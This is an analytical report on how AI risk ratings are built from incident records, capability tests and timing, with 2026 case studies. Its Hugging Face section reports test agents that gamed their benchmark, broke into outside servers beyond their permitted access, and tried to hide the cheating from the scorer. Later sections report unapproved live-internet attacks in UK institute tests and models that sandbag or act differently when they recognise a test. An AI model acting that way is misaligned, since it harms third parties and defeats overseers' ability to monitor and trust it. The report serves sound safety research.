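Investigators can learn more from a single attack if they recover the attacker's tools. On 25 October, an attacker used two recently disclosed flaws in PHP, a web programming language, to break into servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) counts 25 servers, three of them in a US government-affiliated environment, while *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) counts 24 firewalls. The security firm Dream found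 Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool, installed on the attacker's systems. It also found a hacking platform set up to use DeepSeek models and Moonshot AI's Kimi models, both from Chinese developers.

The style of the attacker's code suggested that AI had helped to write it, but style does not identify the model. Nor does the presence of Claude Code prove that a Claude model did the work, since users can connect the tool to other developers' models. Even if investigators established that all three developers' models had helped, they would still need a rule for dividing the responsibility:

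| Rule | Servers assigned to each developer's model | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Each model gets full responsibility | 25 | 75 |
| The models share it equally | 8⅓ | 25 |
| A model is responsible only if the attack would have failed without it | 0, if the other two could have replaced it | 0 |

When three models contribute to the same incident, holding each fully responsible counts the damage three times, while dividing it equally doesn't account for what each model did. Under a strict but-for rule, a model is responsible only if the damage would not have happened without it, so all three could be cleared.

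Developers can sometimes tell from their own logs which system was behind an incident, but the NCSC reports that attackers also rely on cheap open models and on illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. A reseller's customers may all appear to the developer as one account. With an open model, the developer may have no logs, and someone else may have retrained the model to remove its safeguards. If so, it is debatable whether the damage should count against the original model, the altered version or both.

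### What an empty record can mean

If a model has no incidents on record, it may be incapable of serious harm. But there are other possible explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What could end the clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Weak capability | The model fails thorough tests even without safeguards | A better way of eliciting its abilities |
| Little exposure | Few people use it, or it has no access to anything important | A wider release |
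| Good safeguards | Logs show that it refused or blocked real attempts at misuse | A new way around the safeguards |
| Successful defence | Attackers tried to use it, but their targets stopped them | A target with weaker protection |
| Luck | Near misses, or very few serious attempts so far | The next serious attempt |

Harm may also have occurred without anyone noticing it, linking it to AI or admitting it. A long clean record under heavy use makes some of these explanations less likely, but a rater still needs other evidence to choose among the rest.

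The AI Incident Database leaves out much of the evidence that a system is dangerous. Under its rules, if a robot starts to move dangerously and a worker cuts the power, the event is a near harm. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. Editors also normally exclude failures confined to tests, as well as harmless demonstrations of security flaws. These limits are sensible for a database of harm, but they can make a dangerous system with excellent safeguards look the same as a harmless one. The International Nuclear Event Scale partly avoids this problem because it also rates failed defences.

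The PHP flaws of October 2026 show that a nearly empty incident record can be misleading. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) includes them among flaws that AI discovered. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, and organisations around the world rushed to protect themselves. By 26 October, there were confirmed successful attacks but no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

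The flaws were clearly not harmless, and too many websites depend on PHP for exposure to have been low. Successful defence is a plausible explanation, since the fixes came quickly. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that researchers saw attempts on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and that mass activity began soon after the fixes. Many attempts and few known break-ins could mean that defences worked, or that victims had not yet noticed.

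At least some of the public record was late. The attacker whose tools Dream recovered broke into the 25 servers on 25 October, and the public learned of it on 28 October. Anyone who rated the danger from public reports on 26 October would have missed an attack that had already reached a US government-affiliated network. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes another case, in which attackers obtained login secrets from a European government body and showed signs of using AI agents.

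The clean record before October had been misleading too. A small team of PHP maintainers had known of the bug for two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026). A lack of known attacks in that time would have reflected how few people knew about the bug, not how much damage it could do. In late November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same attack path.

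By December, Irei was asking whether the October alarm had been justified or the security industry had overreacted. The number of break-ins cannot answer that question, because it would be low whether the emergency response had worked or had been unnecessary. Investigators could get closer to an answer by comparing organisations that installed the fixes at once with similar ones that delayed, and checking both groups for unreported intrusions.

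## How well do capability tests predict real effects?

Tests can show what a model can do, which incident records mostly cannot. Whether the model harms anyone also depends on who gets hold of it, what they try to do and how well others defend themselves. In 2026, cybersecurity tests gave good warning that AI models could break into real companies. But experiments on persuasion found much larger effects than a chatbot had in everyday use, and written biology tests suggested that models would help novices more than they did in the laboratory.

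### The steps between a score and harm

Even if a model does well on a test of exploiting software flaws, several other things have to go wrong before it hurts anyone.

| Step | Question | What a typical test does |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Is the score close to the most the model can do? | Evaluators try to bring out its full ability, but cannot be sure they have |
| Access | Can a dangerous person use the model without its safeguards? | Evaluators grant access and often remove the safeguards |
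| Intent and skill | Will that person try, and can they direct the model well? | Evaluators supply the goal and write the instructions |
| Obstacles | Can they get the materials, money, attention or cooperation they need? | The test leaves most of these out |
| Defence | Will the target stop the attempt or limit the harm? | Defences are simplified or missing |

Evaluators deliberately simplify the later steps to measure what the model could contribute if everything else were in place. A high score is therefore a warning about what is possible, and estimating how often harm will occur requires separate evidence about the other steps.

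### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that many people who worry about advanced AI skip most of the steps between a model's capability and its real effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A better model gives people more power only after someone builds it into a product and organisations rearrange their work around it, which they do slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They add that humans became powerful by accumulating technology while their brains stayed much the same, so they see little point in comparing AI with an unaided human brain.

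Narayanan and Kapoor reason similarly about misuse. An email that asks someone to click a link may be ordinary marketing or an attempt to steal a password, and a model that writes it usually lacks the context to distinguish the two. They would put most of the defences elsewhere, such as in email filters and web browsers. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at persuading others to act against their own interests.

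But many of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe affect only people who follow rules. A hospital has to test a diagnostic system, train its staff and satisfy regulators, while a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that defenders can use it that day too. This is a good answer for hazards that defenders can fix quickly, such as a flaw in a web browser, but a weaker one for hazards such as a new disease.

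The objection that some capabilities are themselves ways of gaining power is harder to answer. A model that is good at hacking can obtain passwords, servers and private data that nobody gave it. It can then use the same ability that evaluators measured to get past the obstacles and defences meant to limit its effects. Safety policies are also mostly about rare events, where one success may be enough to cause a catastrophe even if almost every attempt fails at some step.

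### Persuasion in a test and in everyday use

Persuasion is a good place to check the argument, because researchers have measured both the capability and something close to its everyday effect.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

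The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Many of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their old conversations, but it still moved opinion by 4.1 points more than they did.

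AI lost this lead when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation under those limits, compared with about 37 without them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. These results fit poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about AI persuasion, but they do not quite refute the prediction, because giving away part of a £1 bonus hardly goes against a person's own interests.

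Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- People in the first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- People in the second group used an ordinary chatbot.
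- People in the third group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, which reproduced the large effects of earlier tests. The covert chatbot had to hide its purpose and could argue only when the subject arose, and the comparison does not show which limit mattered more. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

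The political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it helps to explain the gap. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply it to AI. In simplified form:

share persuaded = share who receive the message × share of those who accept it

Suppose an advertisement reaches half of all voters and persuades 1% of those it reaches. Only 2% of voters discuss the election with a chatbot, which persuades 10% of them. The advertisement persuades 0.5% of all voters and the chatbot 0.2%, although the chatbot would score ten times as high on a test of persuasiveness. Researchers pay participants to complete the conversation, so nearly everyone receives the message and the experiment measures only whether they accept it.

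Reaching people also costs money. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that after allowing for this cost, Chen and colleagues estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving may have grown since. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But saving a quarter or a half of its costs, while useful to a campaign, is far from giving it control over public opinion.

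The effects also fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A conversation the day before an election could therefore matter much more than one several months earlier.

Some tests may measure the wrong thing. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models try to get UK adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two studies, a conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. The researchers found no significant correlation between how much a model or instruction changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. Telling a model to give plenty of information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures.

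The first study compared only 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the second only eight strategies, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, a ranking of models by their effect on opinions would have been a poor basis for predicting which would get people to act. One likely reason is that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

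Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of superhuman persuasion by AI outside experiments. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is better evidence for this view than the lack of known cases, because most conversations with chatbots are private and people may not notice why they changed their minds. A small effect could also matter if it reached enough people. The company behind a popular chatbot could reach 100 million users, and if the 1-point shift held for all of them, it would change a million people's answers.

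### Laboratory work and software

The steps that biology tests leave out are mostly physical. In 2025, AI models overtook experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on questions about practical problems in virology, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities.

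In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped beginners do laboratory work by hand. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. Over eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core set of laboratory tasks.

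AI may still have helped the novices. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI might have reduced the novices' success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Written tests had suggested a larger benefit. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on biology problems that required no laboratory.

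A beginner may get an excellent answer from a model and still have unsteady hands, misjudge a sample's appearance or ask the wrong question. Someone with laboratory training has already overcome many of these problems and might benefit more from the same answer. Models have also improved a lot since mid-2025. The trial is good evidence that scores on written tests overstated how much models from that time helped novices, but much weaker evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

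A similar gap appears in software development, where nobody is trying to do harm. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and fit it into a product, and users have to want it. An evaluator who measured only how much code AI could write would have forecast an increase in finished software about six times too large.

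### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Cybersecurity has fewer such gaps because a model can carry out most of an attack itself. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were supposed to be solving problems in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, without internet access.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
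| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, but on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| 8 July | The main phase of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face reaches its height |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it publicly, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert prompts an investigation |
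| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

These dates come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

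The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and some internal data. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

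Tests had given good reason to think that models could carry out an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, as the research group Epoch AI argued the day after OpenAI accepted responsibility for it. Its *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points to several tests in which the latest models found flaws in real software and used them to attack realistic systems. In one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could both consistently take over a simulated corporate network built by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute thought this would take human experts several working days. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, though a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of it.

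The test results existed before the attack and covered models without their usual safeguards, which was also how OpenAI was running them. Warnings are easy to find in hindsight, though, and Epoch AI concedes that nobody could easily have predicted the details. OpenAI also wrote on 21 July that abilities seen in simulations apply to real systems.

The intrusion also bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Nobody had given the agents access to the internet or power over Hugging Face's servers, but they obtained both through the capability that the test was measuring. Hugging Face's defenders eventually stopped them, so the later steps still limited the harm.

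### What the tests had not shown

A hacking test measures what a model does when someone tells it to hack a chosen target. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The tests had shown hacking ability, but the intrusion also depended on disposition, meaning what a model tends to do in a given situation.

OpenAI first thought that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to ExploitGym. Forlini reports that METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, later examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. They concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers by cheating, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring system worked so that they could hide the cheating from it. About 700 agents eventually took part.

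They gained nothing from it, because the version of the scoring system OpenAI used did not check how a model had found its answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour partly to impossible or nearly impossible problems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents could also reason for a very long time and rarely gave up. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around their restrictions.

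Two near misses had given some warning of what the agents might do unasked, more than a high score in hacking could give. Epoch AI mentions that the UK institute had recently given a model an impossible cybersecurity problem by accident, and the model tried to get into the system running the test. In May, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

On 28 July the UK institute discovered that AI agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had targeted real people and organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes the institute's finding that in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, or about 8%, an agent took an unapproved action on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions.

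*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the most serious rogue action as an attempt to put malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off misuse filters. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a developer rejected the code and that the institute found no harm from it.

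Both models named in the incident had been able to take over the institute's simulated network, but Mythos 5 accounted for nearly all the unapproved actions. Unless Mythos 5 was also used in far more of the 122 runs than the other model, models with similar capability scores seem to differ greatly in disposition.

Evaluators can also test disposition, but the result depends heavily on the set-up. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. This is reassuring for ordinary users, but it also means that a test under one set of conditions may poorly predict behaviour under others, such as when a company builds its own agent with different instructions.

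Rare behaviour is especially difficult to find. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, the probability of seeing nothing in 300 test runs is

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

Evaluators need to see a capability only once to know that a model has it, but they need to know how often a dangerous disposition appears. A model that acts on such a disposition once in 10,000 runs would do so about 100 times in a million runs after release.

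### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it infers that someone is testing it. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK institute described a replay of its incident. Newer Claude models attacked less often and more often described the situation as a test. They may have become safer, or they may have behaved better because they treated the situation as a test. Counting attacks in the same test cannot separate these explanations.

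A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real setting for a test. Anthropic found four other incidents in which evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an error had connected it to the internet. A model might reasonably do things to an imaginary company that it would not do to a real one.

But this does not explain everything that happened in the UK. Mythos 5 attacked just as often when the institute replayed the scenario and told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so evaluators who had only interviewed it about its views would have misjudged its behaviour.

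A model that recognizes it is being tested can also lower its capability scores by deliberately performing badly to avoid restrictions. Evaluators can look for this in the model's written reasoning or train the model further to see whether hidden abilities emerge, but neither check is certain to work.

### Scores that are too low or too high

More commonly, a score is too low because evaluators have not found the best way to use a model. Simon describes an experiment on 19 models and more than 42,000 people in which extra training for persuasion mattered more than a model's size. An evaluator who tested only the ordinary version of an open-weight model would have underestimated what a campaign could do by retraining it. A short test might also have made the models in the Hugging Face incident look harmless. OpenAI let some of the agents reason for far longer than its customers can, and those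 that reasoned most were the main drivers of the attack. Developers may also have reasons not to search too hard for dangerous abilities.

Tests also become less informative once models reach the maximum score. If two models take over a simulated network every time, the test cannot show which is better at hacking, or how either would do against a better-defended network. A perfect score, such as Astra's on ExploitBench, gives only a minimum for the model's ability.

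Scores can be too high because a model has seen the answers in its training data or has cheated. The ExploitGym agents cheated, so their scores overstated how well they could solve the problems as intended. But the way they cheated was more alarming than an honest high score would have been, so a reader who knew only that the score was inflated would have drawn the wrong lesson.

Other scores are accurate but come from tests that are easier than real conditions. Participants in persuasion experiments are willing to listen, and in the first study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues they typically gave the AI about 14 minutes of attention. A simulated company may have no security staff to notice an intruder. But real attacks can also be easier than the tests. Most criminals do not need to defeat a hardened browser because they can look for a business with outdated software, and Britain's National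 Cyber Security Centre found that AI-assisted attackers in autumn 2026 were exploiting familiar weaknesses. A model that fails the hardest hacking tests could therefore still do considerable damage.

### Which harms tests predict best

Tests predict harm best when the model can perform most of the steps itself, the test has a clear measure of success and the test targets resemble the real ones. Cyberattacks meet these conditions better than the other harms for which there is good evidence. Even for cyberattacks, tests predict which kinds of attack are possible much better than how many will occur, because the number depends on criminals' choices, on defenders and, as OpenAI discovered, on the models' dispositions.

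Written biology tests have been a poor guide to what novices can do in a laboratory. They may be a better guide for people who already have the practical skills, but the trial of novices cannot show whether they are. A randomised trial is more useful than another written test if it uses current models and tests the people the threshold concerns.

How well persuasion experiments predict real effects depends largely on whether the target is already paying attention. Election campaigns struggle to get voters to talk to them, so experiments with paid participants probably overstate what AI can do for a campaign. The victim of a romance scam may talk to the scammer willingly for weeks, which is much closer to the experimental conditions, so the large effects found in the experiments might carry over. However, neither the political conversations nor the £1 donations show how often someone would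 hand over their savings.

Capability tests are better at ruling out a harm than at predicting one. A low score is good evidence that a model won't enable a harm if evaluators searched hard for the ability, the model was not hiding it, and the test was no harder than the real task. A model that cannot help even when evaluators remove its safeguards and supply everything else the task requires is unlikely to help a criminal who lacks that support. A high score leaves open whether the harm will be frequent, rare or absent. To find out, evaluators have to study the people, obstacles and defences that the test left out.

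## How late does each kind of rating arrive?

A damage-based rating usually arrives long after a system becomes dangerous, because people first have to use the system, suffer harm and trace the harm back to it. A capability rating can be ready before release, but it can still be late if the tests are out of date or the developer has already been using the model internally. How much the delay matters depends on how quickly AI changes and whether people can undo the harm.

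### From release to response

In this invented case, a damage-based rating takes effect a year after release:

| Stage | What happens | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The developer makes the model available | 0 |
| Adoption | People begin using it widely enough for serious harm to be likely | 3 |
| Harm | The model malfunctions, or someone misuses it | 3 |
| Detection | A victim or investigator notices the harm | 1 |
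| Attribution | Investigators trace the harm to the model | 2 |
| Rating | Officials decide that the record justifies a higher tier | 2 |
| Response | The developer adds safeguards or withdraws the model | 1 |

Adoption and the discovery of damage take much longer for some systems than for others. OpenAI, which could examine its own agents' records, connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion within two weeks of the main attack. A hiring program's slight bias against older applicants could go unnoticed for years. Adoption may take days for a new version of a popular chatbot, but much longer for a system that hospitals have to test first.

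The new reporting laws shorten only the time between noticing an incident and reporting it, because their deadlines start once a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to suspect one.

### How far AI moves in a year

If a capability doubles at a steady pace, its growth during the lag is:

growth = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a relevant capability doubles every four months. It doubles three times during a 12-month lag, so the newest systems in use when the response begins are 2³ = 8 times as capable as the one the rating describes. The rating may still be accurate for that system, but many users will have moved on to a different model.

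METR has measured a pace close to this. It estimates how long human experts take to complete various software tasks, then finds the length of task at which an AI model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50% time horizon. METR (2026) updated its estimates in January using a larger set of tasks, and its doubling times imply the following growth over a 12-month lag:

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months |
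|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The invented figure of eightfold growth is therefore realistic for recent years, though uncertain. METR's margin of error for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, or growth of about 5 to 11 times a year.

Progress may have sped up since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a METR report from early November on AI research at Anthropic. Using a different measure of capability, METR estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the pace has doubled, a 12-month lag now covers as much progress as a 24-month lag did before. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in one of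 its four metrics, possibly because the models in that test had only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

A time horizon eight times as long does not make a model eight times as dangerous. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the trend is more relevant to cyberattacks than to persuasion or laboratory work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the tasks are "cleaner" than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

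The horizons are less certain than their growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The lag calculation uses only the doubling time, so these errors affect it little. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the growth between two models stays the same.

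Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is improving more slowly at real work than at METR's tasks. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as those OpenAI has found in its own work. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one. If Naam is right, a year-old rating is less outdated for ordinary office work than METR's trend suggests. It could still be badly outdated for hacking, where many tasks have a clear goal and an attacker can try again after failing.

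### When a late rating is too late

Suppose an AI billing system overcharges 1,000 customers a month. If the response takes 12 months, the system overcharges 12,000 customers. A quicker rating would be better, but waiting for evidence of harm is tolerable here because the company can refund the customers and learn what to fix.

Waiting for damage is much worse when the harm is irreversible. If a model helps someone release a new pathogen, raising its rating afterwards may help prevent a second outbreak, but it does nothing for the people who died in the first. A large enough catastrophe could also destroy the institutions that would have investigated it and changed the rules.

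Once a model's weights are released, the response stage may never end. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could turn both off for everyone. If it had published their weights, other people would have kept their copies. A later rating could still warn defenders and influence decisions about the next model, but nobody could recall the copies already released. Anyone deciding whether to publish weights therefore has to consider what people might get the model to do years later, with better tools and further training.

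### How many clean years would be enough?

If catastrophes are rare, a system would need an extremely long record without one to show that it is safe.

Suppose an event has the same probability *p* in every trial and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without an event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

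This shortcut, the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If *p* were higher than 3/*n*, there would have been more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on *p*.

A model-year is one model in use for one year. Bounding the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 per model-year would take 30,000 model-years without one, or 300 years if 100 models were in use at any time.

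Short records can be dangerously reassuring. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed in 1986. Nine clean flights give an upper bound of 28% on the chance of losing the shuttle per flight. (The shortcut gives 33%, but it is accurate only for about 30 or more trials.) The whole shuttle fleet had flown 24 times without a loss, which lowers the bound to 12%. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1.5%. At that rate, 24 flights in a row would succeed about 70% of the time, so nobody could have used the early record to tell the shuttle from a much safer spacecraft.

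AI systems fit the rule even less well because their failures aren't independent. Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so a new way around its safeguards may work on every copy the same day. Models from different developers may also share training data, methods and software. If the 30,000 model-years came from 300 groups of 100 similar systems, and all the systems in a group would fail together, there would be only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

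The probability also changes over time. Many of the clean years would come from older models with weaker abilities and less access to important systems, and attackers keep learning. A dangerous disposition might appear only in rare conditions, such as the impossible tasks that contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion. A clean record is therefore most useful for a system that stays the same and does the same job in similar conditions, so it is more useful for a billing program than for a frontier model.

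### Capability ratings can also be late

Evaluators have trouble building tests as fast as models improve. METR's January update expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that would take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. Yet METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do most of it. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest.

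Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the pace since 2023, models would take almost 16 months to progress from the bottom of that range to the top. A prompt test can therefore leave evaluators as uncertain about a model's ability as they would be with information more than a year old. METR now labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In November, METR was still warning of this problem in the title of a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure*.

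Testing also takes time. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and it skips some releases because its staff is limited. Developers can start testing their own models earlier, but outsiders then have to rely on the developers' results until someone else can check them.

A model's measured ability can also rise after release, even if the model stays the same. METR ran GPT-4o on the same tasks with two sets of testing software and got time horizons of 6 and 9 minutes. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes in August 2025 to 214 minutes the following January, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. The margins of error on the two GPT-5 estimates were wide enough for both to be compatible with the same true ability. But users may discover real improvements by giving a model better tools or instructions than its evaluators did. A rating from before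 release would not reflect these improvements until someone repeated the tests.

Rules that require a rating only before release also miss the period when developers use a model themselves. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion, so a test scheduled for its release would never have taken place. Google's policy partly addresses this by covering some large-scale internal use. Casper and colleagues propose that governments require developers to register frontier models whether or not they plan to release them.

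Finally, evaluators may finish their tests without reaching a clear answer. OpenAI spent 25 days unable to rule out that Astra had reached its Critical tier, though it tightened its controls in the meantime. If a company rated a model "cannot rule out" and carried on as usual, people would be exposed to any danger until it had an answer. And if it gave every new model that label, nobody could tell from it which ones were more dangerous.

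### The cost of acting too early

A rating can also come too early and lead to restrictions years before a system could do serious harm. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released it that November after finding no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller versions. GPT-2 was very weak by current standards, and the fears look exaggerated in hindsight. But delaying one model for nine months was a minor loss, and we can't tell from the lack of misuse whether a quicker release would have been equally harmless.

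Restrictions can also remove protection. The June 2026 export controls kept Mythos 5 from cyberdefenders for more than two weeks, and the flaws they didn't find in that time count against any benefit from denying the model to foreign intelligence services.

Suppose a restriction costs $2 billion a year in lost benefits, and a regulator imposes it four years before a model could cause a $100 billion disaster. The restriction would prevent that disaster completely. Acting early costs $8 billion by the time the danger begins. If the regulator waits for the disaster instead, the expected loss is $100 billion multiplied by its probability:

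| Chance of disaster if the regulator waits | Expected loss from waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 billion | Wait |
| 8% | $8 billion | Equal |
| 20% | $20 billion | Restrict early |

A third choice, restricting the model just before it becomes dangerous, would cost less than either, but we would have to know when that will be. Tests are valuable largely because they can narrow down the date. The calculation also treats a disaster as a sum of money, which makes little sense if society might never recover from it.

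Early restrictions make it harder to learn whether they were necessary, because a model that few people can use will probably have few incidents whether or not it is dangerous.

### Should governments wait for evidence?

David Collingridge described a general version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can still change its course easily, but they don't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Ratings based on early tests arrive before governments know the effects, while damage-based ratings arrive when change is already difficult.

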